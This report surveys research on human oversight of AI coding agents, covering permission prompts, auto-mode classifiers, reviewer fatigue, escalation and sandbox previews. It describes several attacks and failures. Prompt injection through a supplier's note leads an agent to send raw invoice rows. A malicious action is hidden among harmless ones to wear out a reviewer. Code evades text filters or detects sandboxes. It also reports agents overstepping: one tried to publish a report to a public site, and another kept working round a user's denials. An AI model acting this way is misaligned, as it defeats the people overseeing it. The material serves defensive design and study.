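Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier examines each action before it runs and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual prompts.

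In an example from Anthropic's own offices, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next. Such a block doesn't count as an override here because no person made the decision. A company that switches to automatic review may therefore see its override rate drop sharply even as fewer harmful actions get through.

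The programmer Simon Willison (2026) objects that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, but he agrees that it is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. His blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, has the same title as Anthropic's.

How much the classifier's 11% miss rate matters depends on how often agents propose dangerous commands. If a company's agents issue a million commands a year and 100 are dangerous, then at the rates in the seeded test, people would let about 86 of those through and the classifier would let through 11. That is a big improvement, but a single command can wipe a production database, so 11 may still be far too many.

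Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks switched off, which left almost nothing for it to block. The evaluation provides better evidence for automatic review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with an automatic reviewer.

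Attackers also adapt. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote synthetic attacks to test the classifier, which missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which the instructions for running a program's tests include installing a package that steals data. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims and would rather run agents without access to anything that could cause harm.

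Restricting an agent's access makes the outcome depend less on anyone's vigilance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating the agent as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though people missed most of the dangerous commands in its own test. The advice could be right if people pay more attention when they are asked rarely and know the stakes are high, but the test didn't cover that situation.

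### Rules set in advance

Users can also reduce the number of prompts by deciding some questions beforehand. One group of 35 people did this in Yan's experiment with a simulated agent, where no participant had a software background. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

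The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 but gave weaker protection. People who set rules blocked 97 of the 245 actions that went beyond the user's request (about 40%), while people asked to approve each action separately blocked 59.6%. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar among those who had been in the experiment from the start.

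Participants postponed most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that the agent asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 had run under an "allow" rule. Every private-information action went beyond the request, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything the request needed, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". That was a reasonable choice because they didn't know in advance that all of these actions would be excessive.

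It is unclear why this group approved so much. People who had to decide on every action separately allowed only 40% of the same seven actions. Part of the difference may be selection, since the people most opposed to an action could have set it to "never" and so not seen a prompt. But the group as a whole blocked less even counting automatic blocks. Setting rules may have made people feel that the system was already protecting them, although Yan didn't test this. Participants felt equally in control with and without rules, so that feeling isn't a reliable measure of protection.

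### Why people caught more in Yan's experiment

Yan's participants who approved each action separately refused only about 6% of the actions the task required, so they were distinguishing excessive actions from required ones rather than simply refusing a lot. Some of the excessive actions they allowed were harmless. Thirty of 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call would raise the share of excessive actions they stopped from 59.6% to 68%.

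Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%. Fatigue can't account for most of this difference, because even early in their sessions they caught only about 17%. Several features of the two experiments probably matter more:

- Seven of Yan's 18 actions went too far, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command in a whole session.
- Yan's prompts described each action in ordinary language, with the amount of money, the recipient or the data involved. The testers had to recognise danger in a command.
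- Before they began, Yan's participants answered eight questions about what they would let an assistant do, which may have put them on their guard.
- Supervising the agent was their only job, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. The testers were also trying to get coding work done.

Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. A programmer's situation at work is more like that of Anthropic's testers, because harmful commands are rare and most prompts are routine. Her catch rate is probably closer to theirs than to the 59.6%, unless she knows her own system much better than they knew the test environment.

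### What practitioners report

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about these decisions and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the permissions questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

These answers are hard to reconcile with a catch rate of one in seven, unless people overstate how careful they are or read dangerous commands without recognising the danger. Salerno and colleagues relied on self-reports and recruited mainly through professional networks and social media, so the real share of careful readers could well be lower.

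People may also check risky requests more carefully than routine ones. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56.1% said they would never give an agent full administrative control of their computer. If they behave this way, a high overall approval rate is less worrying, because most of the approvals are for low-risk steps such as reading files. An auditor could check this by computing the approval rate separately for each type of action.

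Time pressure makes this selectivity harder. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that if he had three hours to deliver, he would read nothing and test the result afterwards.

The interviews also show why a denial in the log may not be a successful override. After one practitioner refused several of Codex's requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether it still respected the limits he meant to set. If a user refuses to let an agent open a file of passwords, she probably also doesn't want it to get the passwords from somewhere else. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend separate controls for refusing one action and for ruling out a whole approach. Until such controls exist, an auditor who counts denials also has to check what the agent did next.

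They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference. This matters for systems that learn which actions to allow from users' past choices. If a user hurriedly approves 50 prompts to meet a deadline, such a system may stop requesting approval for commands she never read.

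## Do pause-and-check prompts and escalation shortcuts help?

If people approve AI recommendations too quickly, designers can add pause-and-check prompts or escalation shortcuts. A pause-and-check prompt delays the decision, or asks for a specific check, before the person can accept a recommendation. An escalation shortcut lets the person pass the decision to a colleague or superior with a click. Both take time and attention, which reviewers are often already short of.

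### Forms of pause

A step that interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision is known as a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". At the triage desk, where a tool recommends level 3 for a man with chest pain, a pause could take several forms:

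- A forced wait: the recommendation appears late, or the nurse can't confirm it for ten seconds.
- A decision made first: she enters her own level before she sees the tool's.
- A specific question: she has to name one finding that would make level 3 too low.
- A selective confirmation: an extra step appears only where a mistake would be dangerous, for example with chest pain.

A wait before the recommendation appears doesn't count towards intervention latency, but a ten-second lock on the confirm button raises every latency to at least ten seconds, even if the user doesn't spend that time checking the recommendation. Once a hospital installs such a lock, an auditor can no longer spot unexamined approvals by their two-second latencies. Asking the user for a decision before showing the recommendation makes auditing easier, because it records the independent judgement that Lee's framework calls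 for.

### Waiting for the advice

The best-known experiment on such pauses is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Its 199 online participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they clicked to see the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or made their own decision first and could then revise it.

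| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With the forcing designs, people caught 52% of the AI's wrong suggestions, up from 36%. But in half of those cases they replaced the AI's ingredient with another wrong one. People with no AI did much better on the same questions, so the designs removed only part of the harm from wrong suggestions.

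Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point. A quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so 19 more right answers per 100 wrong suggestions should have added almost 5 points. The shortfall implies that people using the forcing designs did about 5 points worse when the AI was right. This is a rough inference from averages, but it suggests that the pauses also made people reject some good advice. A hospital might accept that tradeoff if following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

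Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, so the time each one takes may be the best reason to choose one over another. A 30-second wait would take up 10% to 17% of the 3 to 5 minutes that a triage nurse has for each patient. Entering a triage level before seeing the AI's recommendation would add little time if she forms her own view anyway.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate suggestion (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They were also slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), though that difference could be due to chance. People tended to handle wrong suggestions best when they liked and trusted the design least, so a user survey could lead an organisation to remove the pauses that work.

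The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement despite a wrong suggestion rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. A pause may therefore do least for reviewers who don't enjoy effortful thinking, the group an organisation most wants to reach.

Barber, Karahalios and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, varied only how long an algorithm took to respond in simple visual recognition tasks. When it responded more slowly, participants followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, they said they used the wait to think about their own estimate and compare it with the algorithm's. This is better than distrusting good and bad algorithms alike, but the drop in following bad algorithms,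 which would raise the catch rate, was the weaker of the two effects.

Delays can also make people trust an algorithm less. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* suggests that this is because people think prediction is easy for an algorithm, so they don't take a slow answer as a sign of careful work. A designer who adds a wait should probably tell users that it is there to give them time to think, or they may conclude that the software is poor.

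### More time after the advice

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, gave people time to decide after they had seen the advice. In a first experiment, 47 participants predicted whether students would pass a course while seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers had told them that the AI was 85% accurate, but only 58% of its predictions in the test were right. In 8 of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, which made these cases much like seeded errors. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case and couldn't move on early.

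Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other cases they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, however long they had, so the extra time doesn't seem to have made them more likely to disagree in general. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the confidence interval for the gain from the 15 extra seconds runs from 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

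Participants also had to finish within the time limit, and 15 of the 47 said they frequently used all of their time. Some of the improvement may have come from relieving time pressure rather than from making people pause. If so, an organisation should give reviewers fewer cases per hour, and locking the confirm button would achieve little.

A second experiment with 479 people tested whether time helps more when it goes to cases where the AI is unsure. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. This group's accuracy was 61.0%, against 61.5% for people who always had about 18 seconds. This group also agreed less often with the AI's high-confidence predictions. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the longer time on low-confidence cases made the AI seem worse than it was.

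Another group had the same time limits and also saw whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high". When a low-confidence prediction was wrong, this group got 43.8% of cases right, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups with an AI. No group saw the confidence label without the varying time limits, so the label alone may explain the improvement. Participants with no AI got 61.8% of those cases right. Hiding low-confidence recommendations may therefore work better than showing them and slowing people down, although it would also hide the ones that are correct.

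All these participants were doing low-stakes tasks and were not responsible for the students or meals. A nurse with a patient in front of her may already think harder than they did, so a pause might add less. She may also be more tired and more practised at clicking through screens.

### How often an agent should stop for confirmation

An AI agent works in many steps, so its designer has to decide how and how often it should pause. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise existing agents on tasks such as booking a hotel. Seven disliked checking the work only at the end. When something looked wrong, participants usually reviewed the history from the beginning, found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

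Zhou and colleagues turned this routine into a model that chooses when to ask for confirmation. For each possible next checkpoint, the model adds up the expected time for:

1. confirming the result at the checkpoint;
2. looking through the steps since the last check, if the result is wrong, until the user finds the first error;
3. correcting that error and redoing the steps from there to the checkpoint;
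4. finishing the rest of the task.

An algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest expected time at each stage. In the shopping task, the agent had an 87.5% chance of getting each of 8 steps right, so it had only a 34% chance of finishing without an error. Each step took 20 seconds to redo. If step 1 goes wrong, the agent has to redo 160 seconds of work when the user checks only at the end, but only 40 seconds when the user checks after step 2.

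The best number of checks depends heavily on the agent's reliability. In a simulated 16-step task, the model placed confirmation checks at nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, and only at the end when it got 99% right. The model also spaced checks further apart when each one took longer.

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. The checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but tasks with late errors took 4.5% longer. The extra checks were popular, unlike the forcing designs. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred them, and 77% disagreed that they disrupted the work.

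People would still have chosen some checkpoints badly. They wanted fewer checks on tasks they considered trivial, such as filling a shopping cart, but agents often failed at that.

The 13.5% saving comes from pairs of trials that both contained an error. At the step accuracies used here, about a third of runs would have no errors, and in those runs extra checks only add time. The average saving in practice could therefore be smaller, although a real run can also contain several errors, which would favour earlier checks.

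The model has two larger gaps for safety. It minimises only time, so it treats an irreversible payment like any other step that takes as long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could account for factors other than time and require a check before high-stakes actions. The model also assumes that people who check a result will notice if it is wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' study of existing agents, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials.

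Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, instead use a reliability target to set the number of steps between checks. If each step is right with probability *p*, the chance that *L* steps in a row are right is at least *p* to the power *L*, and the designer picks the largest *L* that meets the target. With 95% reliability per step and a 50% target, the agent can take 13 steps between checks. A 50% target is lenient, and with a 90% target the same agent could take only 2. Li and colleagues also want a check before every irreversible action, which seems right however reliable the agent is.

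### When more prompts make oversight worse

If the reviewer never tired, an extra prompt could cost time but not safety. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption and simulates a reviewer whose attention runs out. No people took part in the simulation, which works as follows:

1. A coding agent proposes 125 actions. Turan labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking.
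2. An AI guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. It runs those below a threshold and sends the rest to the reviewer, so a lower threshold means more prompts.
3. The reviewer catches a dangerous action with a probability that depends on how many reviews she has already done.
4. A dangerous action gets through if the guard runs it or the reviewer misses it.

The reviewer's probability of catching a dangerous action is

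*reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))*

With a capacity of 25, she catches everything for the first 25 reviews. Her reliability then falls by 2 percentage points with each further review. It is 50% after 50 reviews and reaches its minimum of 20% after 65.

Turan ran the simulation with different thresholds to find the share of actions the guard should send to her:

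| Capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An extra prompt helps if the action is dangerous and the reviewer catches it. But it also makes her less reliable on every later prompt, and once the share of actions sent to her passes the optimum, this loss outweighs the gain. If the reviewer never tired, the same guard should send her almost every action, because Turan weights a missed action of the worst kind 50 times as heavily as a needless prompt.

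An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, one guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. After 50 routine actions, much of her attention was used up and the attack succeeded 40% of the time. With a guard that sent only 26%, the attack never succeeded until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, it succeeded roughly 80% of the time against either guard.

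Turan acknowledges that the main result follows directly from assuming that reliability falls with each review. The simulation shows what fatigue would do, not how fast real reviewers tire. Anthropic's testers did catch fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but they missed most of them from the start, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfect. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, so the formula would have to change to model someone who takes breaks.

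The best shares of 64% and 72% shouldn't serve as targets either. Two thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation were dangerous because he deliberately chose hard cases. Most of what a coding agent does at work is safe, so the best share there is probably far lower. The results support using fewer prompts but not removing them altogether, since a reviewer who had to look at everything still stopped between 31% and 61% of the dangerous actions, and having no reviewer would have stopped none.

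Cutting prompts doesn't guarantee more careful review. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance saw fewer prompts but also blocked fewer excessive actions. This is compatible with Turan, since even the 18 prompts that the others saw would not tire a reviewer with a capacity of 25. But Yan's result means that a company should measure the catch rate before and after it removes prompts.

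### Should people have to give reasons?

Many systems, including the EDIT triage system, prompt users for a reason only when they override a recommendation. This makes accepting easier, so a tired nurse with a mild doubt may accept. Giving a reason also creates a record that a manager could use against her, whereas accepting looks like following the system. Polish job centre clerks feared this when they left the software's profiles unchanged.

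The argument for asking users why they overrode a recommendation is that developers otherwise know only that something was wrong. If 40 nurses write that the tool ignores how pale a patient looks, the hospital knows what to fix. Auditors can also check the reason when judging whether an override was justified.

Both arguments are sound, but the benefit depends on people giving honest reasons, and many doctors in Riyadh typed nonsense when asked for theirs. A hospital could ask for reasons on a random sample of acceptances as well as overrides. This would make the effort of accepting and overriding more equal and provide evidence about the acceptances. It would collect fewer reasons than a compulsory box, but people might take more care over them.

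When a clerk blocks a payment, the bank should stop it first and ask for the reason afterwards. If clerks had to type a reason before the block took effect, the typing would use up part of the 60 seconds they have to stop the payment.

### Escalation step by step

A clerk who suspects fraud but isn't sure can escalate the payment to a specialist. Software can also escalate, as Turan's guard does when it sends an action to a person. Either way, the designer has to decide what triggers an escalation, who receives it, what they see, how long they have and what happens if nobody answers.

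Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends letting AI agents read data without approval, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and setting stricter rules for actions such as financial transactions and deletions. Fixed rules should determine each action's category, because a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent could follow an instruction hidden there and label a dangerous action as low-risk.

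Whoever receives an escalated case has to be available and able to make the decision. AWS recommends sending requests to a second reviewer or to management if the first reviewer doesn't respond, but a more senior person isn't necessarily a better reviewer. If every doubtful payment goes to one specialist, she can become as overloaded as Turan's simulated reviewer.

AWS also wants the recipient to see the agent's reasoning and data sources and the possible consequences, with the most important points highlighted, because a reviewer who sees only the proposed action can do little more than approve it. But too much context can bias her. If the specialist first reads that the tool cleared the payment and the clerk thought it was probably fine, she may anchor on those conclusions. Showing her the evidence first would be safer.

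The time limit has to fit inside the intervention window. If the window is 60 seconds and the clerk escalates after 50, the specialist has 10 seconds left, which is too few to be useful. The shortcut therefore has to hold the payment as soon as the clerk presses it. If the bank can hold a payment for ten minutes, it might give the first specialist four minutes and the second another four, leaving two minutes for the system to act.

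### If nobody answers

If no specialist answers an escalation in time, the system has to block the action or let it proceed. AWS says the safe fallback is typically to block. Suppose clerks escalate 1,000 payments a month, 5% of them fraudulent, and specialists fail to answer 200 in time. If those 200 are typical, blocking them stops 10 frauds but delays 190 legitimate payments. Letting them proceed avoids the delays but allows the 10 frauds.

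Blocking is then better if a fraud does more than 19 times as much harm as a delayed payment. In general, the break-even ratio of harms is the share of escalated cases that are legitimate divided by the share that are harmful. If half of the escalated payments were fraudulent, the ratio would be 1, so a more precise trigger strengthens the case for blocking.

The calculation leaves out how people react to the default. If unanswered payments proceed, an attacker can flood the specialists with requests and wait for the deadline to pass. If they stay blocked, the same flood stops legitimate business, and managers may press specialists to approve faster. Letting an action proceed by default is easier to defend when someone can fully undo it later.

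Sometimes it isn't safe for a system either to proceed without a human decision or to do nothing while it waits. An automated car can't stop in the fast lane because a remote supervisor hasn't replied, and a triage tool can't leave a patient without an urgency level. The default then has to be the least harmful action available, such as pulling over or treating the patient as more urgent until somebody decides.

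AWS gives no figures on whether its approach prevents harm, and it sells the services that its guidance recommends for building these workflows. The advice is plausible, but an organisation that follows it still has to test it. The organisation could give the shortcut to a random half of its reviewers, plant the same errors in the recommendations everyone reviews, and compare how many errors each half stopped in time.

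### Counting escalations

An escalation is a request for a decision, so it shouldn't count as an override until the recipient rejects or changes the recommendation. Suppose a bank's clerks review 1,000 recommendations, override 30 and escalate 50. Specialists then reject 20 of the 50, accept 25 and leave 5 unanswered. The clerks' override rate is 3%, and the combined rate for clerks and specialists is 5%. Counting every escalation as an override would give 8%. The bank should separately report the first two rates, the 5% escalation rate and the 5 unanswered cases. Those 5 aren't overrides even if the system blocks them by default.

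The bank should also measure waiting time separately, because a clerk could cut her latency to five seconds by escalating everything while customers waited an hour for a specialist. It should record the time from the original recommendation to the final decision and, within that, the time from the escalation until the specialist opens the case. AWS recommends logging when the system notified each reviewer and when they responded, which would supply most of this data. The bank should include the unanswered cases as censored observations.

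## How do sandbox previews help a person decide?

Even with plenty of time, a reviewer can't judge an action if the screen doesn't show what it will do. Permission prompts for coding agents usually show only the command the agent wants to run. For example, "python3 setup.py" runs a script, a common way to install software. Approving the command approves everything in the script, but the prompt doesn't show the script's contents. A sandbox preview runs the action in an isolated copy first, so the person can inspect its effects before deciding whether to allow it on the real system.

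### What the command leaves out

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Harm had already happened in 158 of them. The others covered demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

The way users approved actions contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent run without asking, a setting known as "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do (a few reports involved both problems). These are counts of complaints, so they can't show how often approvals go wrong. The count of 31 may also be too low, because somebody who reports a deleted folder won't always mention what the prompt showed.

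Reading commands carefully doesn't always help. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the tilde is also shorthand for that directory. A user who had asked the agent to delete the file could easily have approved the command.

Software that screens commands by their text has the same weakness. A filter that blocks the usual deletion command doesn't stop a Python script from deleting the same file. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a filter failed because it checked the text of a command rather than its effect.

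### A preview, step by step

To show users the effects themselves, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem (the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files). One of their test projects contains a clean-up script that also deletes the README file and the backups. A preview of that script works like this:

1. YoloFS gives the agent its own view of the files. If the agent edits a file, it edits a copy, and if it deletes one, the file disappears only from this view.
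2. The script runs to the end in that view, so nobody has to predict its effects from its text.
3. YoloFS lists every file that the script created, changed, deleted or renamed. The README and the backups are on the list.
4. The user commits the changes, discards them or leaves them for later. The agent can't commit its own changes.
5. If the user commits, YoloFS applies the stored results to the real files without running the script again.

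Running the script a second time could produce a different result. For instance, a script that downloads the newest version of a package might fetch one version during the preview and another an hour later.

A preview could also let the user accept part of the list, such as deleting the backups but keeping the README. This is riskier with code, where one change often depends on another. If an agent renames a function in one file and updates nine files that use it, accepting only the first change breaks the program. The software should therefore make the chosen changes in the copy and test them together before applying them to the original.

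*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a similar system, CAPER, that previews one command at a time. CAPER saves the state of the agent's container (an isolated working environment), runs the command there and withholds the output from the agent until an approver decides. It keeps the new state if the command is approved and restores the saved one if the command is blocked. CAPER interrupts a human approver as often as ordinary prompts do, but gives them better information. YoloFS leaves the review of changes until the end of a session, so a person makes fewer decisions but has a longer list of changes to review each time.

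If an agent has read a password, discarding its changes doesn't undo that. YoloFS therefore asks the user before a command reads a file that her rules don't already cover. If malicious code hidden in a software build tries to read her login key, YoloFS asks her about that key instead of the build command. If she doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, none of the damage reached the real files. After seeing the list of changes, the agent reversed the damage itself in 8 tasks and accepted the changes in the other 3. The accepted changes included the deletion of a source folder, which the agent took for a normal part of deploying the software.

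A user could still have rejected those three sets of changes, but no users took part, so the test doesn't show whether people would have noticed the problem. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes a strange deletion easier to spot than in a real project.

On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS asked for permission an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. That count excludes the final review. If the user had reviewed each of these small tasks separately, the total would have been 1.4 per task, so YoloFS saves attention only when one review covers several commands.

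A preview lets the user intervene at any point before committing the changes, so a long intervention latency delays the work but doesn't let harmful changes take effect. Previews may also lower the override rate, because an agent that reverses its own mistakes leaves fewer for the user to reject.

### Plans, dry runs and past cases

A list of file differences is one of several kinds of preview:

| Preview | What the person sees | What runs beforehand | What she can miss |
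|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Nothing | Side effects and departures from the plan |
| Dry run | A program's own forecast of its changes | The program, with its changes switched off | Anything missing from the forecast |
| File differences | Files before and after | The action, in a copy | Effects outside the files |
| Replay on past cases | Decisions that a new rule would have changed | The new rule, on old data | Differences between past and future cases |

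In Victor Yocco's example of a plan preview, from *Designing For Agentic AI*, an airline has cancelled a flight, and an agent proposes to cancel the booking, rebook the traveller on a 2:30 pm flight, tell the hotel and email the new itinerary. The traveller can proceed, edit the plan or handle the problem herself. Plans are easy to understand, and Claude Code's users reject them far more often than they reject commands. But Yocco's sample plan doesn't include the price of the new flight, so a traveller could approve every step and then be charged more than she expected.

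Yocco suggests that users should accept more than 85% of plans without edits, and that the team should review the model if users choose to handle more than 10% themselves. He offers these as benchmarks to adjust for risk. The acceptance target is a poor safety measure, because a team could meet it with users who never read the plans. He also suggests a better test, which is to hide the plan and ask people ten seconds later to list its steps. Someone who can't list them probably didn't take in the plan, but being able to list them doesn't mean the person noticed any mistakes in it.

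Many programs that copy files or change servers offer a dry run, in which they report what they would do without doing it. This is quick and needs no copy of the system. But the user has to trust the program to report everything, so a dry run doesn't protect against a malicious script.

Previews on past cases work well for safe levers, such as the senior triage nurse's control over the threshold for level 2. Suppose the preview shows that a lower threshold would have moved 30 of last month's patients from level 3 to level 2, and that 3 of them later needed intensive care. The nurse can then weigh faster care for those 3 against moving the other 27 ahead of other patients unnecessarily.

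The preview doesn't show how much longer everybody else would have waited, unless it also simulates the queue. If the nurse tries twenty thresholds and picks the one that looks best, part of its advantage will be luck, so she should check it on data from a different month.

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a preview that simulates knock-on effects. Before an AI system repairs a failing online service, the software builds a simple replica of the connected services, replays the last five minutes of data and tries out the repair. It then records delays and errors across the other services for 60 simulated seconds. The designers chose these times to balance accuracy against speed. A repair that slowly fills a server's memory could look fine for 60 seconds and cause a crash an hour later.

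### What products show

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026, using public documentation. Fifteen asked users to approve actions while the agent was running, but the information in the prompts varied widely:

- ChatGPT Actions and the default mode of Manus asked little more than whether to allow the action.
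- Claude Code showed the text of a command by default, and the differences when it wanted to edit a file.
- Gemini CLI added an explanation of the risk when it requested wider permissions.
- Devin showed a plan before starting and the code changes afterwards.
- GitHub Copilot's agent mode showed a summary that the user could expand.

Wang and colleagues point out that the most informative displays accompany the rarest kinds of approval. Most prompts are for single commands and typically show just one line of text. The software can preview a file edit by comparing the two versions it already has, but it has to run a command somewhere to show what the command changes.

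A prompt can also offer a much broader permission than the user needs. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex requested approval for a script of several commands and offered to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that edits files directly. Accepting would have let Codex use "sed -i" on any file within reach. YoloFS asks about the file instead, and the user's answer applies whichever command the agent uses.

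For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that gave them little information or control. Sandbox previews could be a third option, but only for actions that software can try out safely.

### Showing the consequence

Some actions are harmful only because of what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks normal, so the approval prompt gives no hint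 that sending the file breaks her instruction.

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 people, 20 per screen. Each person decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The first screen briefly described the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of every earlier step. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around a statement of the consequence, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the steps that supported it.

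| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The catch rate rose from 45% with the short description to 76% with the consequence screen, while the false override rate rose from 8% to 14%. People became more willing to refuse requests. Their sensitivity (*d′*), calculated from the pooled rates, rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, so they also got better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones.

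Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is less certain that organising it around the consequence helped. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People decided about 5 seconds faster with the consequence screen than with the log, but the workload was similar. Both screens took at least twice as long as the short description.

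Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, far more than most people would see at work. If only 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did here, the consequence screen would stop about 3 more unsafe actions than the short description, but it would also block about 58 more legitimate ones. That is worthwhile if an unsafe action does more than about 19 times as much harm as a needless refusal. People who rarely see unsafe requests would probably also catch a smaller share of them.

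The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and they judged made-up scenarios, so professionals might do better or worse.

The consequence screen didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with the consequence screen and 7 of 30 with the log. The experiment also assumed that the statement was always correct. In a separate test, the software meant to produce such statements detected 107 of 120 violations. A reviewer who relies on the statement could easily approve one of the other 13. Hossain and colleagues recommend a further study with deliberately wrong summaries to measure how often people notice the errors.

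### What a preview can miss

A sandbox copy may differ from the real system. A database command that takes a second on a small test copy could lock the real database for an hour. Malicious code may also check whether it is running in a sandbox and run harmlessly until it is outside it.

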